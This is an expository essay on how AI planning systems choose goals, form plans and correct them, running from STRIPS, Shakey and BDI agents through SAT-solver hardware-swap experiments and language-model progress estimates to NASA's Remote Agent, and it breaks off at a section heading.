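# Progress in how AI systems choose goals, make plans and correct them, from the 1990s to 2026

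## The three abilities and what the 1990s already had

Planning and acting is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with machines that pursue goals. Such a machine needs three abilities. It must choose a goal, plan steps that lead to it, and change those steps when something goes wrong. Researchers have written programs to do this since about 1960. Computers have since become vastly faster and cameras far better, but researchers disagree about whether the underlying ideas have also improved. Some think today's AI agents still use concepts that any well-read designer knew in 1999, when a program called Remote Agent took control of a NASA spacecraft.

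Someone tells a delivery robot in an office building to take a parcel from the mail room to room 214. The robot works out a route along a corridor and through a connecting door, sets off, and finds the door locked.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot and the parcel are and which doors are open. An *action* is something the robot can do to change the state, such as driving through a door. A *goal* is a condition the state should come to meet, here that the parcel is in room 214. A *plan* is a set of actions, usually in a fixed order, that should lead from the present state to the goal. *Goal selection* means choosing a goal, and *plan formation* means working out a plan before acting. *Mid-execution correction* means noticing while acting that the plan is failing, and responding.

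Goal selection comes in degrees. In the example so far, the robot selects nothing because a person gave it the goal. If it had five parcels and only enough battery to deliver three, it would have to rank the deliveries and drop two. It would then be choosing, but only among goals that someone else had supplied. A robot would form a goal of its own if it saw water spreading across the corridor and went to find the caretaker, though nobody had ever asked it to look after floors. The boundary is hard to draw, because a programmer may once have written a rule that wet floors should trigger a trip to the caretaker. In that case the programmer supplied the goal, in conditional form. When a system seems to come up with a goal, it therefore helps to check who wrote the rule behind it.

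The robot can respond to the locked door in four ways. It can *retry* by pushing the door again. It can *repair* the plan, keeping most of it and changing the part that failed, for instance by fetching a key and then continuing as before. It can *replan*, discarding the rest of the plan and computing a new one from its current position. Or it can *abandon* the goal and take the parcel back. The literature uses these words loosely. *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990), a survey of the field's first thirty years, applies "replanning" to almost any response to a mismatch between the expected and the actual state. The narrower sense is more useful because repair, unlike replanning from scratch, requires some record of what each step was for.

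### Describing actions: STRIPS and Shakey

The classic way to describe actions to a computer comes from *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), which presented a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a state in which the goal is provably true. Fikes and Nilsson worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where a team developed a wheeled robot nicknamed Shakey from 1966 to 1972 (*Shakey the Robot*). A PDP-10 computer directed Shakey by radio as it drove around a few rooms, pushed boxes and took television pictures.

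STRIPS describes an action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand), its delete list (what stops being true) and its add list (what becomes true). Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, write out the action of going through door d from room r1 into room r2 like this:

- Action: GOTHRU(d, r1, r2)
- Preconditions: INROOM(ROBOT, r1) and CONNECTS(d, r1, r2)
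- Delete list: INROOM(ROBOT, any room)
- Add list: INROOM(ROBOT, r2)

Anything on neither list stays the same, so the programmer doesn't have to write down everything that each action leaves unchanged. A set of such action descriptions is a *domain model*. A *planner* is a program that takes a domain model, a starting state and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions.

Suppose the robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, door D1 connects the two, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds, and fails. It then looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds pushing a box through a door. One precondition of that action, that the robot be in the same room as the box, does not yet hold, so it becomes a subgoal. The robot can achieve it by going through D1. The finished plan is to go through D1 and then push the box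 through D1 into R1.

The description of GOTHRU doesn't mention locks, so a planner using it would send the delivery robot to a locked door. A faster computer would not prevent this error, because the planner could only work out what followed from the domain model that people had written.

Shakey also had a program, PLANEX1, to supervise execution (Fikes, 1971, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*). For each point in a plan, PLANEX1 works out a *kernel*, the minimal set of facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. In the box example, the kernel before the last step includes the facts that the robot and box are both in R2 and that D1 leads to R1. Before each step, the program checks the kernels in reverse order, starting from the one that describes the finished task. If that one holds, the task is done. Otherwise, the program finds the latest kernel that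 holds and executes the step that follows it. The robot therefore skips steps that have become unnecessary by chance and repeats steps that failed.

Fikes describes an anticipated run in which a robot has to push three boxes together using a faulty model of its surroundings. The model puts box B1 in the wrong place, omits box B5, and shows door D1 open when it is shut. The robot bumps into B5, backs off, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. It goes to where B1 should be, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the model. B1 is already next to B2, so the robot skips the step of pushing it there. Then it reaches D1 and finds it closed. No kernel holds any more, so PLANEX1 calls STRIPS, passing it each of the kernels as a possible target. STRIPS finds a route through two other doors, the robot brings box B3 into the room that way, and the last step of the original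 plan completes the task.

Fikes calls the detour replanning, but in the terms used above it is repair, because the new steps are meant to get the robot "back onto the track" of the plan it already had. The completed task is also among the targets PLANEX1 gives the planner, so the same call can produce an entirely new plan. By 1971, then, one design included retry, repair and replanning. It did not include abandonment, since the algorithm Fikes lists can end only in success or in a call for more planning.

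The 1972 paper describes a case even closer to that of the delivery robot. Fikes and colleagues were now storing finished plans with variables in place of particular rooms and doors. They consider a robot that passes through a second room on its way to a third and finds the door between them locked. In some such cases PLANEX can fill in the variables again and send the robot through a fourth room instead, without calling the planner. A recent blog post that borrows the paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes work for the 2026 AAAI conference. That work uses two parts of the 1972 method, replacing constants with variables and reasoning backwards from the goal, to help a program learn rules of action that outperform the best existing planners.

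A robot that made a whole new plan after every step would avoid many of these difficulties without kernels. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson at SRI considered this option and rejected it: "Obviously, such a strategy would be too costly." They were judging by the computers of 1972. If a later machine has enough computing power to replan at every step, it can get robust behaviour this way.

Shakey was still not a general-purpose machine, as its builders acknowledged. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote that research had so far concentrated on what people might one day call "simple" plans, in which one robot follows a linear sequence of actions towards one goal and nothing else in the world changes. Two decades later, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) described the robot, its surroundings and its tasks as quite simple by 1993 standards.

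### Intentions, and when to drop them

In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) considered robots that cannot finish planning before they act, because they have more than one goal and their surroundings change. They argued that existing planners might replan to reach a fixed goal but could not switch to a different goal when the situation called for it. In their example, a robot assisting an astronaut on a space station is fetching a wrench when it notices a warning light for one of the station's jets. It should deal with the jet first and then go back for the wrench.

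In his 1987 book on practical reasoning, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions have a distinct role and can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Someone may want to go to the cinema and also want to stay in. Once she intends to go, she stops comparing the two options and starts working out which bus to catch. Agents based on this account are called *BDI* agents, for belief, desire and intention. According to the later survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, the model has been the basis for much of the research on autonomous agent design over thirty years.

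Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was among the first of them. It has a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of procedures in progress, which serve as its intentions. Each procedure has an invocation condition, which specifies when the procedure is useful, and a body, which is a network of subgoals that can include loops and conditionals. PRS decides how to achieve each subgoal only when it reaches it. For example, a route might start as "go to the end of the corridor, turn right, third room on the left", with the steering decided later. Any new belief can trigger another procedure, even during route planning. Georgeff and Lansky used PRS to control SRI's robot Flakey and report that it showed much of the behaviour in the space-station story, including the fault handling.

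A person chose the goal of fixing the jet by writing the fault-handling procedure and the condition that triggers it. PRS contributed the ranking and the ability to switch tasks and come back. Georgeff and Lansky defend supplying the procedures in advance, pointing out that many plans do not come from first principles and that an agent may acquire them by instruction, learning or training.

Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave the approach a formal logic in which intention has equal status with belief and desire. Four years later Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, published the loop that such an agent runs. Its beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures, and a queue holds events that the agent has yet to deal with. The agent then repeats the following steps:

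1. Read the event queue and generate a list of options.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a basic action now, perform it.
5. Put any new external events in the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop desires and intentions that have become impossible.

When the agent reaches the locked door, the failure enters the queue as an event. The agent then picks an option, which might be to fetch a key, go round or tell the sender, and carries on. The last step allows the agent to give up, which PLANEX1 could not do.

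Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent should store its intentions because it may not have time to work out the best action at every moment. Under decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain prospects, the agent must choose again whenever circumstances change, and they may change again during the calculation. An ordinary computer program has the opposite fault, since it runs to the end even if the task has become pointless. An agent that stores its current choice and reconsiders only after significant events is a compromise between the two. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the agent must be able to recognise at once which changes are significant. Engineers can perhaps specify those changes in advance for runways and wind, but it is much less obvious how they would do so for an office full of people.

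Rao and Georgeff distinguish several rules of commitment, which determine when an agent drops an intention. A *blindly committed* agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with what it has already decided, so the delivery robot keeps pushing at the locked door. A *single-minded* agent accepts new beliefs and drops an intention when they rule it out, so the robot stops once it concludes that it has no way left to reach room 214. An *open-minded* agent will also drop an intention because its desires have changed. If the sender cancels the delivery halfway, only the open-minded robot turns round. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice of rule to whoever builds the system.

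Their working example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and a few for overall jobs such as setting the landing order. The agent that set the order was single-minded, meaning that it kept to a sequence until the aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. A shift in the wind did not make it recalculate as long as every aircraft could still arrive on schedule.

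The published loop is an idealisation. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that it relies on proof procedures that no computer can carry out in general, and they do not explain how to make the first two steps fast. Their practical version keeps only plain facts about the present as beliefs and takes its options from a library of plans written by people. When one team replaced the FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulator with such plans, the time needed to change the simulated pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. With this design, a typical BDI agent of the 1990s was good at switching between goals and recovering from trouble, but it did rather little of the plan formation that STRIPS had done in 1971.

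### Policies instead of plans

STRIPS gives each action one outcome, and so every other outcome counts as a failure. A *Markov decision process* builds the uncertainty in from the start. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a taken in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for taking that action there. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, and not on how the agent arrived. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy picks, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum in

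V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy gives the robot an action for every state, including "in front of a locked door, holding a parcel", so the robot needs no separate mechanism for correction. But the number of states can become very large. Twenty doors that may each be open or locked give more than a million combinations, even before counting the positions of the robot and the parcel. The designer selects the goals by setting the numerical rewards.

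Designers of the 1990s could also have a machine learn its policy by trial and error, called *reinforcement learning*. Brooks's review *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991) mentions two groups that had begun to train robots with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action without first knowing the probabilities, and notes that the learning seemed slow to converge. By 1996 the mathematics, at least, was widely accepted. *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence* (Doyle and Dean, 1996), a report by a working group of leading researchers, credits Markov decision processes with helping to unify theories of planning under uncertainty, fault diagnosis, reinforcement learning and robot control.

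### Brooks's objection to central planning

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought much of this work had taken the wrong approach from the start. He pointed out that Shakey succeeded because its builders had engineered its surroundings very carefully. The rooms were bare apart from large blocks and wedges. The walls were uniformly coloured and well lit, with dark baseboards to mark the edge of the floor, and each face of a block was painted a different shade so that the camera could find the edges. Twenty years later, according to Brooks, nobody had demonstrated a mobile robot that matched all aspects of Shakey's performance in an ordinary office.

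Brooks blamed a shared framework in which a robot senses the world, builds a complete model of it, plans within the model and only then acts. One cycle could take one to five minutes, or longer. Brooks argued that a complete internal model was impossible to obtain and that a competent robot did not need one. His alternative, the *subsumption architecture*, stacks simple layers that each connect sensors directly to motors, with fixed priorities to settle conflicts between them. His six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground under the control of 57 small communicating automata, none of which stored a trajectory for the body. An earlier robot, Allen, had one layer that kept it away from people and obstacles and another that picked somewhere to head for. Allen was therefore already choosing its own destinations in the 1980s, although Brooks had fixed in advance what kind of destination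 it could choose.

Critics replied that the approach was unprincipled and would not scale up to harder tasks. Brooks conceded that performance was hard to evaluate and that the community was divided. McDermott gave what seems to me the better answer in *Robot Planning*, an invited talk from the same year. He suggested that a robot that never plans might do well in its own ecosystem but could not connect its activities to ours. Before a person can send a robot to fetch something, the two must at least share a name for the place, and once the robot has a map, a little route planning takes little computation.

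Brooks's remarks about paint and lighting concern perception, and better cameras and vision programs could answer them without any change to the planner. He also proposed that competent behaviour is possible without a central model, which is a separate question about how to organise a mind and can't be settled by improving perception. Many engineers combined the two approaches. Brooks himself lists projects that put a conventional planner on top of a reactive system, and by the mid-1990s robot builders had working designs with three such layers.

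### What researchers listed as unsolved, 1990 to 1996

Hendler and colleagues reported that finding an optimal plan is NP-hard even for toy blocks on a table, which means that no known method avoids a steep growth in computing time as the problem gets larger. If the effects of actions can depend on circumstances, planning becomes undecidable, so no program can settle every case. McDermott summed up the classical problem as "too hard and too easy". It was too hard because of the search involved, and too easy because a bare sequence of actions is a poor substitute for the program that a real robot needs.

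Hendler and colleagues also noted that most planners assumed complete knowledge of the current state and of the laws that govern its changes. This assumption fails as soon as other people can move things. They recall an SRI film in which the laboratory's founder disrupts Shakey's boxes. PLANEX recovered, but in a world of only a few rooms and boxes. Most planners also didn't learn, so a typical one did no better when given the same problem a second time.

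In 1991, McDermott wrote, the field had no agreed theory of operations on plans, such as repairing them. He imagined a robot that should merge two planned trips because they pass close to each other. The robot would have to find the overlap, build a better plan, and make sure the new plan still accomplished everything important in the old one. The field lacked tools for stating that last requirement, let alone checking it.

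In *Don't Leave Your Plan on the Shelf* (1995), Austin Tate, who had been building planners since the 1970s, wrote that the field was "only now returning to the same level of aspiration" as the SRI researchers of twenty-five years before. He blamed the inherent difficulty of planning and a long fixation on puzzles and the formal properties of search. Only a few years earlier, he recalled, a researcher who gave a planner rich knowledge of its domain could still hear cries of "cheat". Tate had a stake in this dispute, since his own planners relied on such knowledge. He thought the dark ages were over, but he said that hardly anyone was studying how a planner gets its tasks in the first place, a question that had little to do with the dispute.

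In their agenda for the following decade, Doyle and Dean named four core challenges: robust operation in a messy world that nobody can fully anticipate, broad and deep knowledge, natural interaction with people, and some self-understanding. They wrote that a system would surely fail unless it could learn quickly from experience and adapt. Their long-term goals included robots that clean, cook, shop and negotiate, and programs that trade computing time sensibly against decision quality. They also wanted household and industrial machines that infer what their users want and intend, then help bring it about, whereas Shakey's operators had typed in each goal as a formula of logic.

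## What evidence would separate new ideas from faster machines

A household robot that inferred what its owner wanted, as Doyle and Dean hoped in 1996, would clearly improve on Shakey, but it would not prove that its builders had a new idea about planning. They might have run a 1990s program on a computer thousands of times faster, or fitted a camera that let the robot always tell a shadow from a box.

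A *conceptual advance* is a new representation, algorithm, problem definition or source of knowledge. STRIPS introduced a representation for actions, Q-learning is an algorithm, and the Markov decision process changed the problem from finding a plan to finding a policy. A robot that learns by trial and error what its actions do has a source of knowledge that Shakey lacked. Faster processors and better cameras don't count. Replanning after every step, for instance, is an idea from 1972 that faster machines have made practical.

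The definition doesn't specify how big an idea has to be. A slightly better order for trying the options is, strictly speaking, a new algorithm, though few people would call it a new concept. Some ideas are also useful only on a fast computer. Five kinds of evidence can help, but each can mislead on its own.

### Old programs on new machines

The most direct test is a *hardware swap*, which means running old programs on a new computer and new programs on an old one. On the old computer, the new programs should do better than the old ones if methods improved over the twenty years between them, but no better if only the hardware got faster.

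Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran this test on propositional satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver decides whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. SAT is closely related to planning because a program can translate the question "is there a plan of ten steps?" into such a formula, with a variable for each fact and each action at each step.

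Fichte and colleagues gathered old computers from friends, and old source code from other researchers' disks and mailboxes. They settled on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and a 2019 machine with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas. On average they solved these shares:

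| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

With no progress in method, the two rows would have been the same. Starting from the old solvers on the old computer, a new computer alone adds 13.7 percentage points and new solvers alone add 20.5. If the two gains were independent, making both changes would add 34.2 points and bring the total to 60.5%. The actual total is 95.5%, so 35 points, about half of the whole improvement, appear only when the new solvers run on the new computer. The new solvers add 20.5 points on the old computer and 55.5 on the new one, so how much of the progress came from ideas depends on which computer is used for the comparison.

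Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The margin depends on how solved formulas are counted and which old solver is used. If a team gets credit for every formula that at least one of its solvers can handle, the new solvers on the old PC and the old solvers on the new machine tie at 124. Grasp, the only old solver available to a designer in 1999, solved 73 formulas on the old PC and 76 on the new machine, so twenty years of hardware progress added three formulas. Glucose, a new solver, solved 106 on the old PC. However, the choice of formulas may favour the new solvers, since developers had widely used this set for tuning. Fichte and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to other formulas.

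Running old solvers on new machines and new solvers on old ones can show how much of the improvement came from software, but not how much of that came from new ideas rather than good engineering. The central idea in modern solvers is *clause learning*. When the search reaches a dead end, the solver works out which combination of choices caused it and adds a constraint that rules out that combination. Grasp already did this in 1996. Later developers found better ways to store the constraints, discard useless ones and restart the search.

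Some of the other runs come closer to isolating one idea. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written several solvers in a uniform style, without special implementation tricks. His basic solver, which lacked clause learning, solved 4 formulas on the 2019 machine, while his solver with clause learning solved 31 on the 1999 PC. On this comparison, clause learning made a bigger difference than twenty years of hardware progress. But when Fichte and colleagues added a preprocessor, which simplifies each formula before the search begins, the basic solver reached 45 on the 2019 machine, so preprocessing and faster hardware together more than made up for the lack of clause learning.

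*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace that covered SAT, chess, Go, physics simulation and mixed integer programming. Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. She suggested treating the figures as optimistic, partly because problems on which progress is fast attract more attention. Planning researchers can make similar comparisons using the programs entered in their competitions.

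### The same perfect description for both

Brooks's remarks about Shakey's painted blocks suggest another test, which is to give an old system and a new one the same error-free description of the world. If the new system's lead disappears, it came from better perception; otherwise, something else must explain it. The SAT experiment and board games already meet this condition. In the SAT experiment, every solver reads the same formula in a format that dates from 1993.

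Testing how a system corrects a plan while carrying it out takes more care. The robot in the run that Fikes described started with a faulty model, and with a perfect one it would have had nothing to correct. The experimenter therefore has to change the world halfway through, for instance by locking a door, and report the change accurately to both systems, so that any remaining difference comes from how they respond.

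The weakness of this test is that somebody must decide what the problem description contains. Suppose it lists rooms, doors and keys but leaves out the caretaker. A system that has learned elsewhere that office buildings usually have caretakers with keys can't use this knowledge if it may act only on the description. The test would then fail to detect an advance in where systems get their knowledge. It works best for plan formation and is of little use for goal selection, since a complete problem description normally includes the goal.

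### What people must write for each new job

Suppose the delivery robot moves from the office to a hospital. A STRIPS planner needs someone to write the preconditions and effects of calling a lift or handing over medicine. Georgeff and Lansky's PRS needs someone to write procedures and the conditions that trigger them. A designer who uses a Markov decision process must set the rewards, and either supply the probabilities or let the robot learn by trial and error where mistakes do little harm.

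One can count the work people do to instruct a system, in lines or in person-days. If a new system does a job as well as an old one but needs a sentence of instructions instead of weeks of writing, it has a source of knowledge that the old one lacked. If people write as much as before and the system only finds its plans sooner, any advance must lie in the search method or the hardware. The air-combat team that moved its pilots' tactics into a plan library made a real gain by this measure, although people still wrote every tactic.

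Developers may still be supplying knowledge of each domain, but through training instead of hand-written action descriptions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the environments in which their models practise tasks. If a company pays nurses and programmers to build a practice environment for hospital deliveries, it has supplied knowledge of that domain, and a fair count of the human effort includes their work. General text is different because a developer collects it once and uses it for every domain. The most telling test is therefore a job for which nobody prepared the system, though outsiders often cannot check what a company's training included.

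### New systems in old words

Another test is to try to describe a new system using only the technical vocabulary of 1999. If this is impossible, the system almost certainly contains a new concept, but we can conclude very little from a successful description.

Rao and Georgeff's loop fits both a thermostat and a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model acts through software tools and reads the results. The agent's beliefs are the text it has read, its desire is the user's request, and its intentions are its to-do list. The thermostat's "belief" is that the room is cold, its "desire" is 20 degrees, and its "intention" is to run the boiler. One step in the loop is "deliberate", and that word would still describe a program that deliberates well even if it used a method nobody had in 1999.

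The SAT solvers show how the test can miss an advance. A specialist in 1999 knew what clauses, restarts and conflict learning were, and could have followed a description of Glucose. Yet Glucose on the 1999 PC solved more formulas than Grasp on a machine twenty years newer. New words can also make an old idea look new, since researchers often rename old ideas. A stricter test is whether a competent programmer of 1999 could have built the system from the description, given unlimited computing power. A description that only labels the parts would not be enough, because it leaves out how the hard parts work.

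### Asking people who were there

The remaining test relies on the judgement of people who have watched a field for a long time. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, informally collected such judgements in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). At a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI, he asked a few people with twenty years in the field how much of the distance from its starting point to human-level abilities it had covered in that time, and whether progress had accelerated. He and the others estimated about 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration.

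Over the next five years, Hanson asked more researchers the question at workshops and after talks. The answers below come from the *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a list that AI Impacts compiled and later extended.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | none |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | none |
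| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | no answer listed |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | past human level 20 years earlier | no answer listed |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | faster |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | faster |

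Hanson inferred that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. For example, if someone said in 2012 that the field had come 5 percent of the way in twenty years, the whole distance would take 400 years at that rate, with 380 still to go. Counted from 2020, 372 years would remain. AI Impacts calculated the same figure as the median of all Hanson's usable answers in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. A larger survey in 2016 asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, and the median was 36 years. Among the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield, it was 142.

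These forecasts now look far too long, at least for language and software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The error was to assume a steady pace, even though Kautz and Legault both said in the survey that progress had accelerated in the previous five years. Kautz may have been right that between 1996 and 2016 language processing covered a tenth of the distance, and the field may then have covered much of the rest in ten years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

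Expert judgements are also hard to compare because "human-level" is ambiguous. Faltings said that constraint satisfaction had passed human ability twenty years before he answered. Kautz thought it had reached human level by 1996 and had since gone beyond it, while Rossi, in nearly the same subfield, thought only a tenth of the distance to human level had been covered. They were probably picturing different tasks. The question was also about how far a field had come, not what caused its progress. Still, the answers are some evidence against crediting hardware with everything, since most of these researchers saw little progress between 1992 and 2012, even though computers became enormously faster.

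Hanson later proposed judging a field's progress by how researchers had defined the field twenty years earlier, because in hindsight one can always define an area in which progress was great. This rule is more useful than his forecast. For planning, it means judging progress against agendas such as Doyle and Dean's, and not only by tests that researchers chose after programs could nearly pass them.

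### Splitting the gains of language models

A *language model* is a large neural network that learns to predict text. Its *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers usually estimate the contribution of better methods indirectly, as the improvement that extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth.

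Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so reaching the same capability a year later takes about 6 times less compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). This estimate is uncertain because k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the ranges across those families run from no gain to a factor of 50. Because b covers everything except compute, it also includes better training data.

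*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the particular inventions behind that estimate. They trained small models with and without individual improvements, and found that most improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying the measured gains together predicted that training would be 21.7 times as efficient, but models that combined the improvements were only 7.9 times as efficient.

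Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew as they used more compute. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, their curves imply a gain of 352 times from the switch to Transformers, 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and amount of text, and 2.6 times from smaller changes. These gains multiply to about 3,360, and the first two account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

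This repeats the pattern in the SAT table, where the new method gave a larger gain on the new machine. It also means the measured rate of progress depends on the point of comparison. In one example, a series of ever-larger models improves by 63 percent a year when compared with the LSTM but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Developers can therefore record rapid "algorithmic progress" for years by spending more on a single idea. However, Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation stretches results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

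*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the closest equivalent of a hardware swap for language models. Patel and Han held compute fixed and trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, unlike those from solvers and computers. Patel and Han used small models, which benefit more from careful text selection, and they argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made training possible at very large scales.

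All of these experiments leave out much of what developers have done since 2024. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the *pretraining loss* of Anthropic's models, which measures how well a model compresses text before further training. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code and solve problems, and the loss does not reflect this second stage. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149.

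According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms and not only to more compute. The comparison at equal loss doesn't establish this by itself, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and models such as o3 use more compute for each answer. It does show that something important happened after the first stage of training. Designers already had reinforcement learning in the 1990s, but they couldn't apply it to a model already trained on much of the web.

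Even a reliable figure for training efficiency would not show whether anyone had a new idea about planning. A sixfold gain means a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute, but the resulting model may do nothing its predecessor couldn't. Many of the gains come from filtering web pages or stabilising the training of large networks, which have no particular connection with goals or recovery from failure. A good idea about planning may also leave training efficiency unchanged. If someone invented Fikes's kernels tomorrow and built them into the program that runs a language-model agent, the agent might recover better from a locked door, but training the model would take as much compute as before.

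The Transformer is a conceptual advance since 1999, but in processing sequences rather than in planning. A network built on it may have learned from text what actions are possible and what they change, which would give planning a new source of knowledge. Training loss can't show whether it has, so researchers have to give the model planning problems and check whether its plans work.

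## Spacecraft: Remote Agent in 1999 and Perseverance since 2023

Spacecraft need radiation-resistant processors, which improve much more slowly than the chips in ordinary computers. The main processor of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, runs at 133 MHz, less than a third of the clock speed of the 1999 PC in the SAT experiment. Faster hardware is therefore less likely to explain any improvement in planning software on spacecraft than elsewhere.

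Two planning programs did similar work on NASA spacecraft 24 years apart. Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, for about 35 hours in May 1999. The Onboard Planner has run Perseverance's daily schedule since 5 October 2023. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California worked on both.

### The four parts of Remote Agent

Operators usually control a spacecraft by sending it a timed list of commands, which they have checked against every known constraint. With Remote Agent, operators specified only which goals to achieve in a given period, and the software worked out the commands (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*).

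The *mission manager* stored the goals for the whole mission. It selected those for the next period, added a forecast of the spacecraft's state at the start of that period, and passed both to the *planner/scheduler* as a planning problem. The planner/scheduler then searched for a plan that satisfied constraints written by people. Unlike STRIPS plans, its plans could include overlapping activities with flexible start times. Specialised programs, such as the one for navigation, could supply information the planner requested and submit further goals.

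The *executive* broke each activity down into commands, sent them and monitored progress. If a task failed, the executive could try another method or request a recovery action from the *fault-diagnosis module*. This module compared the commands with readings from the spacecraft and used a model of the components to infer the state of each. If no recovery worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan from the mission manager.

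A simulated fault in May 1999 shows how the parts worked together. The plan was to photograph asteroids, to help the spacecraft work out its position, and then turn the camera off. The team simulated a camera switch stuck on, so the executive's command to turn the camera off had no effect. No recovery action could free the switch, and the plan failed. The mission manager then posed a new problem that started from the actual state, with the camera on. The planner returned a plan that left the camera on and allowed for its power use.

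This was replanning in the narrow sense, because Remote Agent discarded the old plan, whereas Shakey's PLANEX1 would first have looked for a way back to it. Unlike PLANEX1, Remote Agent could also work out what had broken. In another test, a sensor appeared to fail, and the software had to decide whether the sensor or the device it was measuring was at fault. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) compares this to a warning light in a car, which may come on because of a fault in the engine or just in the light itself.

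People chose the goals, but Remote Agent could drop some of them. The periods for navigation pictures were too short to photograph every asteroid on the list, so the planner had to reject low-priority requests. Operators on the ground could also change the goals while a plan was running.

### The run of May 1999

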